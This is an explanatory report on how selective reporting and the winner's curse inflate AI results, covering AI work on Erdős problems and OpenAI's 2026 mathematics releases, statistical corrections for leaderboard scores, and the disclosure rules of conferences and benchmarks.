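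Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* compares best-of-N to several students who work separately and submit only their best solution. Everyone knows which six problems were set at the Olympiad, but a company can choose from thousands of open problems, and nobody outside knows that it tried one unless it says so.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, wrote that much of the public evidence about AI in research suffers from severe reporting bias, because "successes are announced and failures are not". Developers also often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing power used and how much of the answer was already in the literature.

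### How many Erdős problems AI has solved

The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website the problems posed by Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century. At the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked open. The list became a popular test for AI, but a problem marked open may already have a solution that nobody has told Bloom about.

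That month Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Mathematicians had already published those solutions. Weil deleted the post after a backlash, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) correctly says that the model located published solutions to the same ten problems. Finding them was useful, since mathematicians had been wasting effort on problems that had already been solved, but it is a different ability from solving the problems.

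Google DeepMind then ran the most informative early study. Its research agent Aletheia, which writes proofs, checks them and revises them, tried 700 conjectures marked open on Bloom's site. The system's own checking cut the answers down to 200 that experts could grade:

| Stage | Answers | Share of the 700 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Answers graded by experts | 200 | 29% |
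| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| Seemingly new | 5 | 0.7% |

Of the 200 graded answers, 137 were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were correct only under a reading of the question that Erdős didn't intend, often a trivial one. Of the remaining 13, eight were for problems already solved in the literature and five seemed to be new, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts four new solutions. A less careful company could have combined the 50 and the 13 and announced 63 correct answers to open problems.

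Even 0.7% is hard to interpret as a success rate, because the automatic checker may have rejected some correct proofs and the 700 problems varied greatly in difficulty. The researchers concluded that the problems they resolved had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were difficult.

Tao estimated in early 2026 that the true success rate of AI tools on Erdős problems was only one or two per cent, and that the successes were concentrated among the easiest problems. More than 600 problems were still open, so that rate would yield roughly six to twelve solutions, enough for a steady supply of announcements.

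### The cost of the failures

Models improved quickly during 2026, and Bloom wanted a test in which solving obscure problems couldn't inflate the results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) fixed a list of 68 conjectures before running any model. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their difficulty and interest, and included only those for which a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

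A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because the disproof cost $405.

They then gave Astra many more attempts, often with larger budgets, and reported those separately:

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
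|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others tried more than once | 0 of 172 | – |

The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. A presenter who counted only the cheapest success on each problem could truthfully announce five solutions that cost about $1,600 in computing.

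Astra solved two problems every time and never solved most of the others. Its results on the business tasks in Thinkingbox were similar. It may still be able to solve some of the 56, since it made only about three attempts at each.

### What OpenAI disclosed about its 2026 results

OpenAI's 2026 announcements vary widely in how much they reveal about failures. In May the company announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek quotes the company as saying it had been testing the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", which could mean ten problems or several hundred.

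On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results, all with Lean proofs. The announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, calls them "a selection". It says that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 and that people wrote the papers with the model's help, but it doesn't say how many problems were tried. Willison (2026), who read the $2,000 as the limit for each result, noted the same day that OpenAI had not reported how many problems had used up that much without a solution.

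A month later theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten. Nobody has confirmed it. If it is right, the success rate was about 2%, and if each failure cost as much as a success, the whole effort cost about $100,000 instead of $2,000.

The Navier–Stokes result of 8 September is the opposite case, a very large effort on a single problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, checked in Lean, that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. The computing cost millions of dollars, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

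These figures describe the effort that succeeded. To estimate how often such efforts succeed, a reader would also need to know which other famous problems OpenAI had attacked on this scale. The 10,000 agents were not 10,000 independent attempts, so the result doesn't imply a success rate of one in 10,000.

How much of the method came from people is in dispute. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The answer would change how much credit the AI deserves for the idea, but the theorem is true either way.

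OpenAI was much more open about the hundreds of results it released on 6 October. It published 722 papers on 372 problems, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 it said it had given the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions therefore number about 234, or 6% of the problems tried. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, and it listed those changes publicly.

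The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put that very roughly at $100 to $1,000, which again leaves out the cost of failed attempts. About 17 problems were tried for every full solution, so if failures cost as much as successes, each solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. Failures may well cost more, as they did in FrontierMath Erdős, where successful attempts stopped early and failed ones ran until they had used up their budget.

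Less is known about human guidance. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them, so readers can't see how much mathematical insight the other prompts contained. The most celebrated result, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, didn't come from that procedure. A proof of the full hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

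### The choice of problems sets the success rate

Even an honest count of attempts isn't enough to predict how a model will do on a new problem, because the success rate depends on who chose the problems and why. Leech and colleagues contrast October's 9% with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse, since a company that tries its model on a few dozen promising problems will get a higher rate than one that tries it on 4,000.

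Other researchers have picked problems for different reasons. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, favouring those whose solutions are comparatively easy to check. Four AI models graded the answers, and GPT-6 Astra solved 14% of the problems on average. The First Proof project asks mathematicians for problems they have solved but never published. In its second batch, answers to seven of the ten problems received a passing grade from expert referees, who could ask for minor revisions.

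| Problems | Who or what chose them | Number | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Erdős study | Everything marked open on Bloom's site | 700 | 0.7% (new solutions) |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | Bloom, for difficulty and interest | 68 | 3% |
| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI | about 4,000 | 6% (full solutions) |
| OpenProblemBench, GPT-6 Astra | Researchers, partly for ease of checking | 82 | 14% |
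| First Proof, second batch | Mathematicians who already had a proof | 10 | 70% |

The First Proof figure is also a best-of-four result, since a problem counted if any of four AI systems solved it. The models also differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank them. But FrontierMath Erdős and OpenProblemBench both tested GPT-6 Astra, and its success rate was almost five times as high on one as on the other.

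Counting solutions also takes judgment. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an agent from Tsoukalas and colleagues that tried all 353 Erdős statements in a public Lean collection and resolved nine. Those nine belong to only seven problems, because the collection splits some problems into parts and variants, and the agent unambiguously resolved only four of the seven. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) introduces a set of open problems. The public GPT-6 Astra solved none of them when given two hours for each. OpenAI tried its internal models on the set and returned proposed solutions to 21 problems, and the researchers who built the set consider ten of these genuine.

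In December 2026, LessWrong contributor djbinder published *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which ranks open problems by how often papers mention them rather than using a list chosen by an AI company. Of the 100 most discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the highest total for a single year was four.

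Announcing only successes can't inflate a count of 32 solved problems on a list of 100, because the other 68 stay on the list. The count is strong evidence that AI has changed mathematics, but it isn't a success rate for any one system, because it combines the work of several companies and doesn't include the number of attempts. Some of the problems may have taken hundreds of failed attempts. The companies solved at most 32% of the problems they tried if they tried all 100, but they may have solved 80% if they tried only 40.

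### Where failed attempts change what a result means

In experimental science, the number of attempts affects how likely an announced result is to be true. An experiment can come out positive by chance, and a researcher who runs enough experiments will get some positive results even if every idea tested is useless.

Suppose an AI system tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good. Its experiments confirm 80% of the good ideas and, by chance, 5% of the bad ones. That gives 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 36% of its positive results are wrong. If only ten of the 1,000 ideas are good, it gets eight true findings and about 50 false ones, so 86% of its positive results are wrong. A reader who sees only the positive papers can't tell which case applies. In mathematics, a proof checker practically never accepts a false proof, so the 900 bad ideas would have produced no theorems.

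Scientific publishing had this problem long before AI. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that journals prefer positive results, so a model trained on published papers learns from a record that leaves out most failures.

The best-known attempt to automate the whole research process is the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. It proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the papers. In March 2025 Sakana reported that a paper written entirely by the system had passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Sakana's staff had looked through the generated papers and submitted the three they thought best. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it before publication, as agreed beforehand with the organisers.

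One acceptance in three submissions is compatible with any long-run acceptance rate from about 1% to 91%, and that range applies only to papers that people had already picked. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does, and Sakana itself judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. The result showed that the system could write a paper good enough for a workshop, but it was weak evidence of how good its papers usually were.

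Chance findings were less of a worry in this case because the accepted paper reported that its method hadn't worked, and the workshop had asked for negative results. They would matter much more if someone used such a system to produce thousands of papers and submitted only those with exciting results. Reviewers would see each paper on its own and wouldn't know about the failed experiments.

Reporting practice is much better in protein design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins that attach to target molecules, with some help from specialised models. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), which summarises a report in *Nature*.

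Laboratories in this field routinely report hit rates like this because they have practical reasons to record them. A design is only a sequence of amino acids until somebody pays to make the protein, so a team orders a batch and tests all of it in the same way, recording failures and successes in the same table. The next laboratory also needs the rate to decide how many designs to order. At 11%, 26 designs give a 95% chance of at least one that binds. By contrast, a failed attempt at a proof leaves only a long transcript that nobody has a reason to keep.

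The number of designs tested also helps show whether the hits are real. Suppose the laboratory test wrongly reports binding for 1% of proteins that don't bind. If 11 of 100 designs are hits, most must be genuine, because the test would produce only about one false alarm. If 11 of 1,000 designs are hits, all of them could be false alarms, because the test would produce about ten. Readers can't distinguish these cases if an announcement mentions only the 11 hits.

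Hit rates also leave out information. The 11% rate covers only the designs that reached the laboratory. Specialised models helped OpenAI choose those designs, so the rate among everything GPT-6.2 proposed may be lower. An average across targets can also hide large differences. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, a specialised protein designer introduced in 2024, had hit rates from 9% to 88% on seven targets, but none of its designs worked on an eighth, a protein involved in inflammation.

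## Correcting a winning score for the winner's curse

Statisticians have several ways to correct for the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest of several noisy scores to be partly luck. They measure it as the average gap between the winner's test score and its true score, which is the share of tasks it would solve given an unlimited supply of similar ones.

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions for oil drilling rights, which Capen, Clapp and Campbell described in a 1971 paper, *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*. Nobody knows how much oil a tract holds before drilling, so each company bids according to its own estimate, and the company with the most optimistic estimate tends to win. Suppose a tract is worth $50 million, and ten companies make estimates that are right on average but have a standard deviation of $10 million. The highest estimate will be about $65 million,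 and a company that bids its full estimate will lose money on most of the tracts it wins.

In 2006 Smith and Winkler described a similar problem that arises without rival bidders, which they called the optimizer's curse. A manager who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. A developer choosing among its own model versions is in the manager's position, while a public leaderboard is more like an auction. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and AI researchers call both the winner's curse.

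Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA or Luck?* that among equally good systems, scores near the top of a leaderboard, not just the winning one, tend to be too high, and scores near the bottom tend to be too low.

### Twenty equally good versions

Suppose the developer in the earlier example tests 20 versions of its model instead of ten, again on 500 tasks, and every version has a true success rate of 70%. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high, or about 73.8%.

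The bias is smaller when the versions face the same tasks, as they usually do, because only the luck they don't share affects which one wins. If the correlation between versions' results on a task is 0.5, the winner will score about 72.7%, and at 0.8 about 71.7%. Shared luck can still make the published score a few points too high or too low, and either is equally likely.

The next table shows the average effect of three common remedies, assuming independent errors. In the right-hand column, the versions' true success rates differ, with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of two percentage points.

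| | Versions equally good | Versions differ |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's score on the 500 tasks | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| Winner's true success rate | 70.0% | 72.6% |
| Score on 500 new tasks | 70.0% | 72.6% |
| Score after splitting the tasks in half | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Score after shrinking towards the average | 70.4% | 72.5% |

### Testing the winner on new tasks

The developer can test the winning version on 500 new tasks and publish only the new score. The new tasks played no part in the choice, so the choice doesn't inflate the new score. This works however the developer chose the winner, even if nobody knows how many versions there were. It requires enough new tasks of the same kind, which can be expensive to write. The new score also has a margin of error, about four points either way with 500 tasks.

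A developer can easily lose the benefit of retesting. Pooling the old and new results gives an average of 71.9%, which keeps half of the error. Arena's ratings have the same problem if they include old votes. If the developer retests the top five versions and publishes the best new score, that score will be about 72.4%, because the developer has also used the new results to choose the winner.

A score can also drop on new tasks because they are harder, rather than because of the winner's curse. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) mentions a case in which researchers built a new test set for a heavily reused benchmark. Accuracy fell a great deal, mainly because the new data differed from the old, not because of years of selection on the old test.

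### Splitting the tasks

A developer who can't get new tasks can split the existing ones, using 250 to choose the winner and reporting its score on the other 250. In the example, the winner will score about 75.4% on the first half and 70% on the second.

Each half has only 250 tasks, so the standard error of the reported score rises from about 2 points to 2.9, and the developer is more likely to pick the wrong version. When the versions differ, the winner chosen on 250 tasks is about half a point worse than the one chosen on 500, which is why the table shows 72.1% instead of 72.6%. Splitting fails if the developer has already used all 500 tasks to decide what the 20 versions should be, since neither half is then fresh.

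The developer can instead choose the winner on all the tasks and use the splits only to estimate the bias. It splits the tasks at random a few hundred times, each time picking the winner on one half and recording how much its score drops on the other. Here the average drop would be 5.4 points. A full test is less noisy than half a test, so the developer multiplies this by √½ to get 3.8 and subtracts the result from 73.8%. That again gives 70%, but this method requires the task-by-task results of all 20 versions.

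### Shrinking scores towards the average

Shrinking uses the other versions' scores to judge how much of the winner's lead is luck. If 20 versions' scores vary about as much as they would by luck alone, the versions are probably about equally good, and the winner's true score is probably near the average. If the scores vary much more than that, some of the lead is real.

Tweedie's formula, which the statistician Bradley Efron applied to selection bias in a 2011 paper, makes this exact:

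corrected score = z + σ² × (slope of log f at z)

Here z is the observed score, σ is its standard error, and f is the curve that describes how all the observed scores are distributed. Above the peak of the curve, f is falling, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. If f is a bell curve with average m and variance v, the slope is −(z − m)/v, and the formula becomes

corrected score = m + (1 − σ²/v) × (z − m)

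When the versions are equally good, v is about equal to σ², so the multiplier is close to zero and the correction lowers the winner's score almost to 70%. When their true rates have a standard deviation of two points, the multiplier is about 0.49, and the winner keeps about half of its lead.

The developer has to estimate v from only 20 scores. If those scores happen to have a standard deviation of 2.4 points instead of 2, the formula will treat some of the luck as real and give the winner about 71.2%. Errors like this are why the average in the table is 70.4% and not exactly 70%. If the versions are tested on the same tasks, σ² should include only the luck that they don't share, or the correction will be too large.

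Shrinking can also underestimate a system that really is exceptional. Suppose 19 versions have a true rate of 70% and one has 80%. The bell-curve formula would cut the best version's score from about 80% to between 75% and 76%, because it assumes that true rates follow a bell curve, which makes a rate so far from the rest unlikely. A more flexible curve for f would help, but its slope near the top would have to be estimated from few scores.

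### Allowing for the fact that it won

In *Inference on Winners* (2024), Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey instead calculate which true success rates are plausible given that this version beat the others. They account for the win because the public would not have seen the version's score otherwise.

In the example, the runner-up will score about 72.9% and the winner 73.8%. The winning version would not have won with a score below 72.9%, so the calculation uses only the part of its bell curve above that. The corrected estimate is about 71.3%, the true rate at which a score above 72.9% would have an even chance of exceeding 73.8%.

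This correction needs no assumption about how the versions' true rates are distributed, but it can leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 77.5%, while an ordinary interval that ignored the selection would run from 70% to 78%. The low end is so low because the win was narrow, and a much weaker version that got above 72.9% would probably also have done so narrowly. With a runner-up at 65%, the correction would be tiny. Andrews and colleagues also developed a hybrid method that performs better when the interval needs to be right only on average across the possible winners.

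The method also has to match how the winner was chosen. Xu and colleagues note that such methods need a separate derivation for each selection procedure, so they are awkward to use when a developer picked a version based on a mix of score, cost and how its answers read.

### Resampling a whole leaderboard

Xu and colleagues use a bootstrap, a method that estimates the effect of luck by drawing new samples from the data already collected. They applied it to a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified from February 2026, when two coding agents, both built on Claude Opus 4.5, were tied for first place with 79.2%. The steps are:

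1. Make a table with a row for each of the 500 tasks and a column for each of the 173 systems, recording which tasks each system solved.
2. Draw 268 rows at random, allowing the same row to come up more than once. Whole rows keep every system on the same tasks, which preserves the luck they share.
3. Rank the systems on these 268 tasks, and subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the 268. In this exercise the 500-task score stands in for the truth, so the difference is luck.
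4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a test with 500 tasks is less noisy than one with 268.
6. Subtract the result from the score on the leaderboard.

The correction for first place is 1.12 points. Since two systems tied, Xu and colleagues averaged the corrections for first and second place, which gives 0.90 points and cuts both scores to 78.3%. They calculated a correction for every other place in the same way.

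The sample size of 268 is 500 to the power 0.9. The standard bootstrap would draw 500 rows, but it would treat small gaps between the leaders as real when they may be luck. Drawing fewer rows adds noise, so nearly tied systems change places more often, as they might on a new test. But if the sample is too small, systems that really differ also change places, and the correction becomes too large.

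The choice of 0.9 as the power is a judgment, and it affects the size of the correction. When Xu and colleagues raised the power from 0.4 to 0.9 on SWE-bench Verified, the correction for first place fell from 1.91 points to 1.12. Of the powers in that range, 0.9 gave the smallest correction on all 14 benchmarks they examined, so the headline figure of 0.9 points is cautious.

The same samples show how uncertain the ranking is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-placed system in 26.4%. For each system, Xu and colleagues calculated a range of places that covers at least 80% of its samples, then grouped systems into tiers whose ranges all share at least one place. The top tier contains 13 of the 173 systems, or 24 if the ranges cover at least 95% of the samples.

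That tier depends on treating the 500 tasks as unrelated, but they come from only 12 software projects. If results on tasks from the same project are correlated, the top tier shrinks to four systems, while the correction for first place barely changes, at 1.16 points. The corrected score is therefore more dependable than the size of the tier.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. When a press release announces a new record by half a point, luck could easily have produced the difference. The seven new leaders may still have been better than the old ones, and the inflation estimate is less certain for 2025 because it comes from the 2026 leaderboard.

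The size of the correction depends heavily on the number of tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Winning score | Corrected score | Systems in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2, general instructions | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
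| WildBench, requests from real users | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

When the leaders are nearly tied, halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that a leaderboard like SWE-bench Verified would need about 630 tasks to reduce the winner's expected inflation to one point, 2,500 to reduce it to half a point and 10,000 to reduce it to a quarter of a point. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, the top tier had more than one system.

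### How well the bootstrap works

To check the bootstrap on real data, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, 200 times. They ranked the systems on one half, corrected the winner's score using only that half, and compared it with the same system's score on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the error from 1.96 points to 0.18. These errors are larger than on the full leaderboards because each half has fewer tasks.

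The correction didn't help everywhere. It removed 4.6 points of a 7.8-point error on the 50 instruction-following tasks. But on Tau2-Bench's telecom tasks, where one system was well ahead of the rest, the original error was only 0.2 points and the correction subtracted 0.6, leaving the score too low.

They also compared methods on 100 simulated benchmarks designed to resemble SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each system's true score. The middle column shows how much too high the winner's score was on average. The last column gives the root-mean-square error, which measures how far a single score typically is from the truth in either direction.

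| Correction | Average overstatement (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinking towards the average | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Bootstrap drawing as many tasks as the test has | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Bootstrap drawing fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Shrinking, which did well with 20 similar versions, removed only 22% of the bias here, probably because a leaderboard of 173 systems includes many weak ones. Scores across the leaderboard vary so widely that nearly all the variation looks real, so the formula hardly moves the closely matched leaders. Shrinking towards the average of the leading group would remove more, but somebody would have to decide which systems belong in that group.

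The last column shows that even the best method leaves a typical error of about a point and a half, because removing the average bias doesn't remove the ordinary noise of a 500-task test. A corrected score of 78.3% is a fairer guess than 79.2%, but the decimal place means very little.

### Prompts tuned on test questions

The winner's curse also affects the choice of prompts. A developer may try many wordings of a model's instructions, often with software that writes and tests them automatically, and then report the score of the best. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a method for this situation that needs a set of questions the tuning software hasn't used.

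The developer first tunes on a small set of questions and freezes a shortlist of candidate prompts. SIREN then randomly splits the unused questions in half. It gives more weight to prompts that score higher on one half, then uses those weights to average the shortlisted prompts' scores on the other half. It repeats this for ten splits and averages the results. To get a margin of error, it calculates how much each question influenced the final figure, through both the weights and the scores, then randomly changes the importance of the questions 2,000 times to see how much the figure moves.

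Using weights instead of picking one winner keeps the margin of error reliable when two prompts are nearly tied. In simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time with a single winner, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% with weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They used 11 small open models, two tuning methods (random search and a program called DSPy) and four computing budgets, giving 44 cases per row of the table. They measured the gaps from a reference value computed with SIREN's own weighting rule.

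| Subject and tuning method | Gap when reporting the best prompt's score (points) | Gap with SIREN (points) | Cases where the best prompt's score gave the right verdict on tuning | Cases where SIREN did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
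| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

Reporting the best prompt's score seems to exaggerate the benefit of tuning by one to three points, and often to lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the tuned system beats the model's default prompt. But most of that exaggeration isn't due to the winner's curse.

SIREN weighted the prompts almost equally in these experiments. Under its default setting, a prompt that scores 35% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 25%, so the reference value is close to the plain average of the shortlist. The best prompt on a list should beat the average prompt, and a developer who deploys the best one gets that advantage.

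Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with how its own choice performed on fresh data. By this measure, the best prompt's score was off by an average of 0.22 points and SIREN's estimate by 0.24, and both methods gave the right verdict in 165 of 176 cases. Luck could inflate the result only slightly, because the shortlists had at most ten prompts and the choice was based on more than 1,000 questions. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the two methods estimate different quantities than that SIREN corrects a large error. The winner's curse would be much stronger with hundreds of prompts and 100 questions.

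SIREN's guarantees also apply only once the shortlist is frozen. They don't apply if a developer looks at the result, writes more prompts and runs the procedure again on the same questions.

### Running the selection where there is nothing to find

Some selection procedures are too complicated for any formula to correct their results. A research team may, for instance, try several models, discard some of the data, change the scoring and show the most impressive examples. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend running the entire procedure, including every choice, on a case where the effect is known to be absent, so that any apparent effect must come from the procedure itself.

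The developer with 20 versions could shuffle the answer key of a 500-question test with four options per question. No version can then do better than 25% except by luck. If the developer scores all 20 against the shuffled key and keeps the best, the winner will score about 28.6% when the versions' answers are unrelated, and less when they are similar. The difference from 25% shows how much the selection adds. Testing only one version against the shuffled key would miss this inflation, because its score would average 25%. Kamitani and Shirakawa warn against partial checks like this, which remove the effect but don't repeat the selection.

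Their main example is software that reconstructs what people are looking at from recordings of their brain activity. Some of these systems include an image generator trained to make realistic pictures, so they can produce a convincing photograph even when the brain recording contributes almost nothing. A suitable control would be to feed the system shuffled recordings, generate the same number of pictures and choose the best by the same rule. If those pictures look as good as the published ones, the realism of the published pictures isn't evidence that the system can read anything from the brain.

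A good control removes the real effect and leaves everything else unchanged, which is sometimes impossible. For example, a developer might use 20 repeated runs of one model as a control for 20 different versions, but repeated runs tend to solve the same tasks, so the control would probably understate the inflation.

### What no correction can repair

All corrections that reuse the original test need information about the systems that lost, or at least how many there were. In the 500-task example, a published score of 75% needs no correction if the developer tested one version, but it is probably about 3.8 points too high if there were 20 equally good versions and 5.6 points too high if there were 200. A reader who doesn't know how many versions were tested can't tell which correction to apply. Xu and colleagues' correction accounts for the 173 systems on the leaderboard, but not for versions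 that their makers tested privately and never submitted.

A single hand-picked example is even harder to correct, because it comes with no score to shrink, no list of tasks to resample and no standard error. People with access to the system can run the same prompt again several times and count the successes, which measures the success rate on that prompt directly but doesn't correct the example.

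Finally, a correction can't remove the effect of test answers that a model saw in training. If a model with a true success rate of 70% has memorised the answers to 50 of the 500 tasks, it will score about 73%. The memorised tasks make up roughly the same share of every random half and every bootstrap sample, so every method that reuses the test counts those three extra points as real ability. Detecting the inflation requires tasks that the model has never seen.

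## Disclosing the sampling budget

To correct a winning score, a reader needs to know how many attempts or versions there were, and often only the presenter knows. Conferences, leaderboards and regulators now ask for parts of this information, but nobody asks for all of it. Most of the rules cover research papers and leaderboard entries, not launch videos or press releases.

### Random samples and conference checklists

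The field's oldest disclosure custom comes from image generation. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, a method for training a program to make pictures, and wrote beneath their examples, "Samples are fair random draws, not cherry-picked." Later papers often show hand-picked samples near the front and a grid labelled "uncurated" further on.

If one image in ten is malformed, a grid of 48 random images has less than a 1% chance of containing no malformed ones, so a presenter is unlikely to get a flawless grid by luck. But the presenter can improve the odds by changing the settings before generating the images. In the 2018 paper on StyleGAN, Nvidia's generator of realistic faces, the caption of one grid calls the images uncurated and adds that the researchers used truncation, a setting that keeps the random inputs close to average. Truncated faces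 look better and vary less, so the setting had removed many likely failures even though nobody picked the images one by one. Readers could allow for this only because the caption mentioned it.

No conference enforces the custom, and it is harder to follow for agents because a single attempt at a task may produce hundreds of pages of logs.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires a checklist with every submission and rejects papers without it. The 2026 checklist asks whether the paper reports error bars or "other appropriate information about the statistical significance of the experiments". The guidelines say that researchers should state what kind of variation the bars measure, such as different random starting values or different test data. They should also disclose whether the whole project needed more computing than the reported experiments, for example because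 of "preliminary or failed experiments that didn't make it into the paper".

This rule comes closer than most to asking for the whole sampling budget. If a paper gives the computing used by one run and by the whole project, a reader can estimate the number of runs by dividing the project's total by the amount for one run. But a paper can also satisfy the rule's wording by stating that there were extra experiments, without revealing whether there were five or 500. Researchers may also answer "No" if they give a reason, and one acceptable reason in the instructions is that error bars would take too much computing.

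### What leaderboards require

SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, became known for accepting only single-attempt results, but a system could still make several attempts at a task and submit one for grading. In May 2024 the team behind the coding assistant Aider (2024) wrote that the leaderboard for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks, "only accepts pass@1 results that do not use hints". Their own entry could make up to six attempts at each task, alternating between two models. It stopped at the first attempt that edited the code without causing syntax errors or failing the project's existing tests. The hidden tests graded only that attempt, so the team counted the result as pass@1.

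This is a legitimate form of best-of-N, because the picker never saw the hidden tests. Aider also reported that the first attempts alone scored 20.3%, which tied the best entry on the leaderboard at the time, and that the full procedure scored 26.3%. Its table of how many tasks ended at each attempt shows that the 300 tasks took at least 475 attempts, or about 1.6 per task, whereas someone who saw only "pass@1" would have assumed one.

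SWE-bench now states that its Verified leaderboard includes "multi-rollout and review type systems" (a rollout is an attempt). To help people compare models, it also publishes results in which every model works inside the same very simple agent. Even these results are not all comparable, because the testers set the temperature to 0 wherever a model allowed it up to version 1 of that agent, and leave it unset from version 2.

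Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks in a computer's command line, goes further and requires repeated attempts. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard*, the guide for entrants to version 2.1, lists these conditions among others:

- at least five attempts at every task;
- standard settings, with no extra time or computing power;
- complete results for every attempt, which become public once submitted.

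Repeated attempts allow the Terminal-Bench leaderboard to report a margin with each score. In rows dated up to July 2026, the top entry scores 83.8% ± 1.2% and the second 83.1% ± 1.1%, so their order could easily be luck. Each row also lists a dollar figure, apparently the cost of the run, which is $553 for the first entry and $2,059 for the second.

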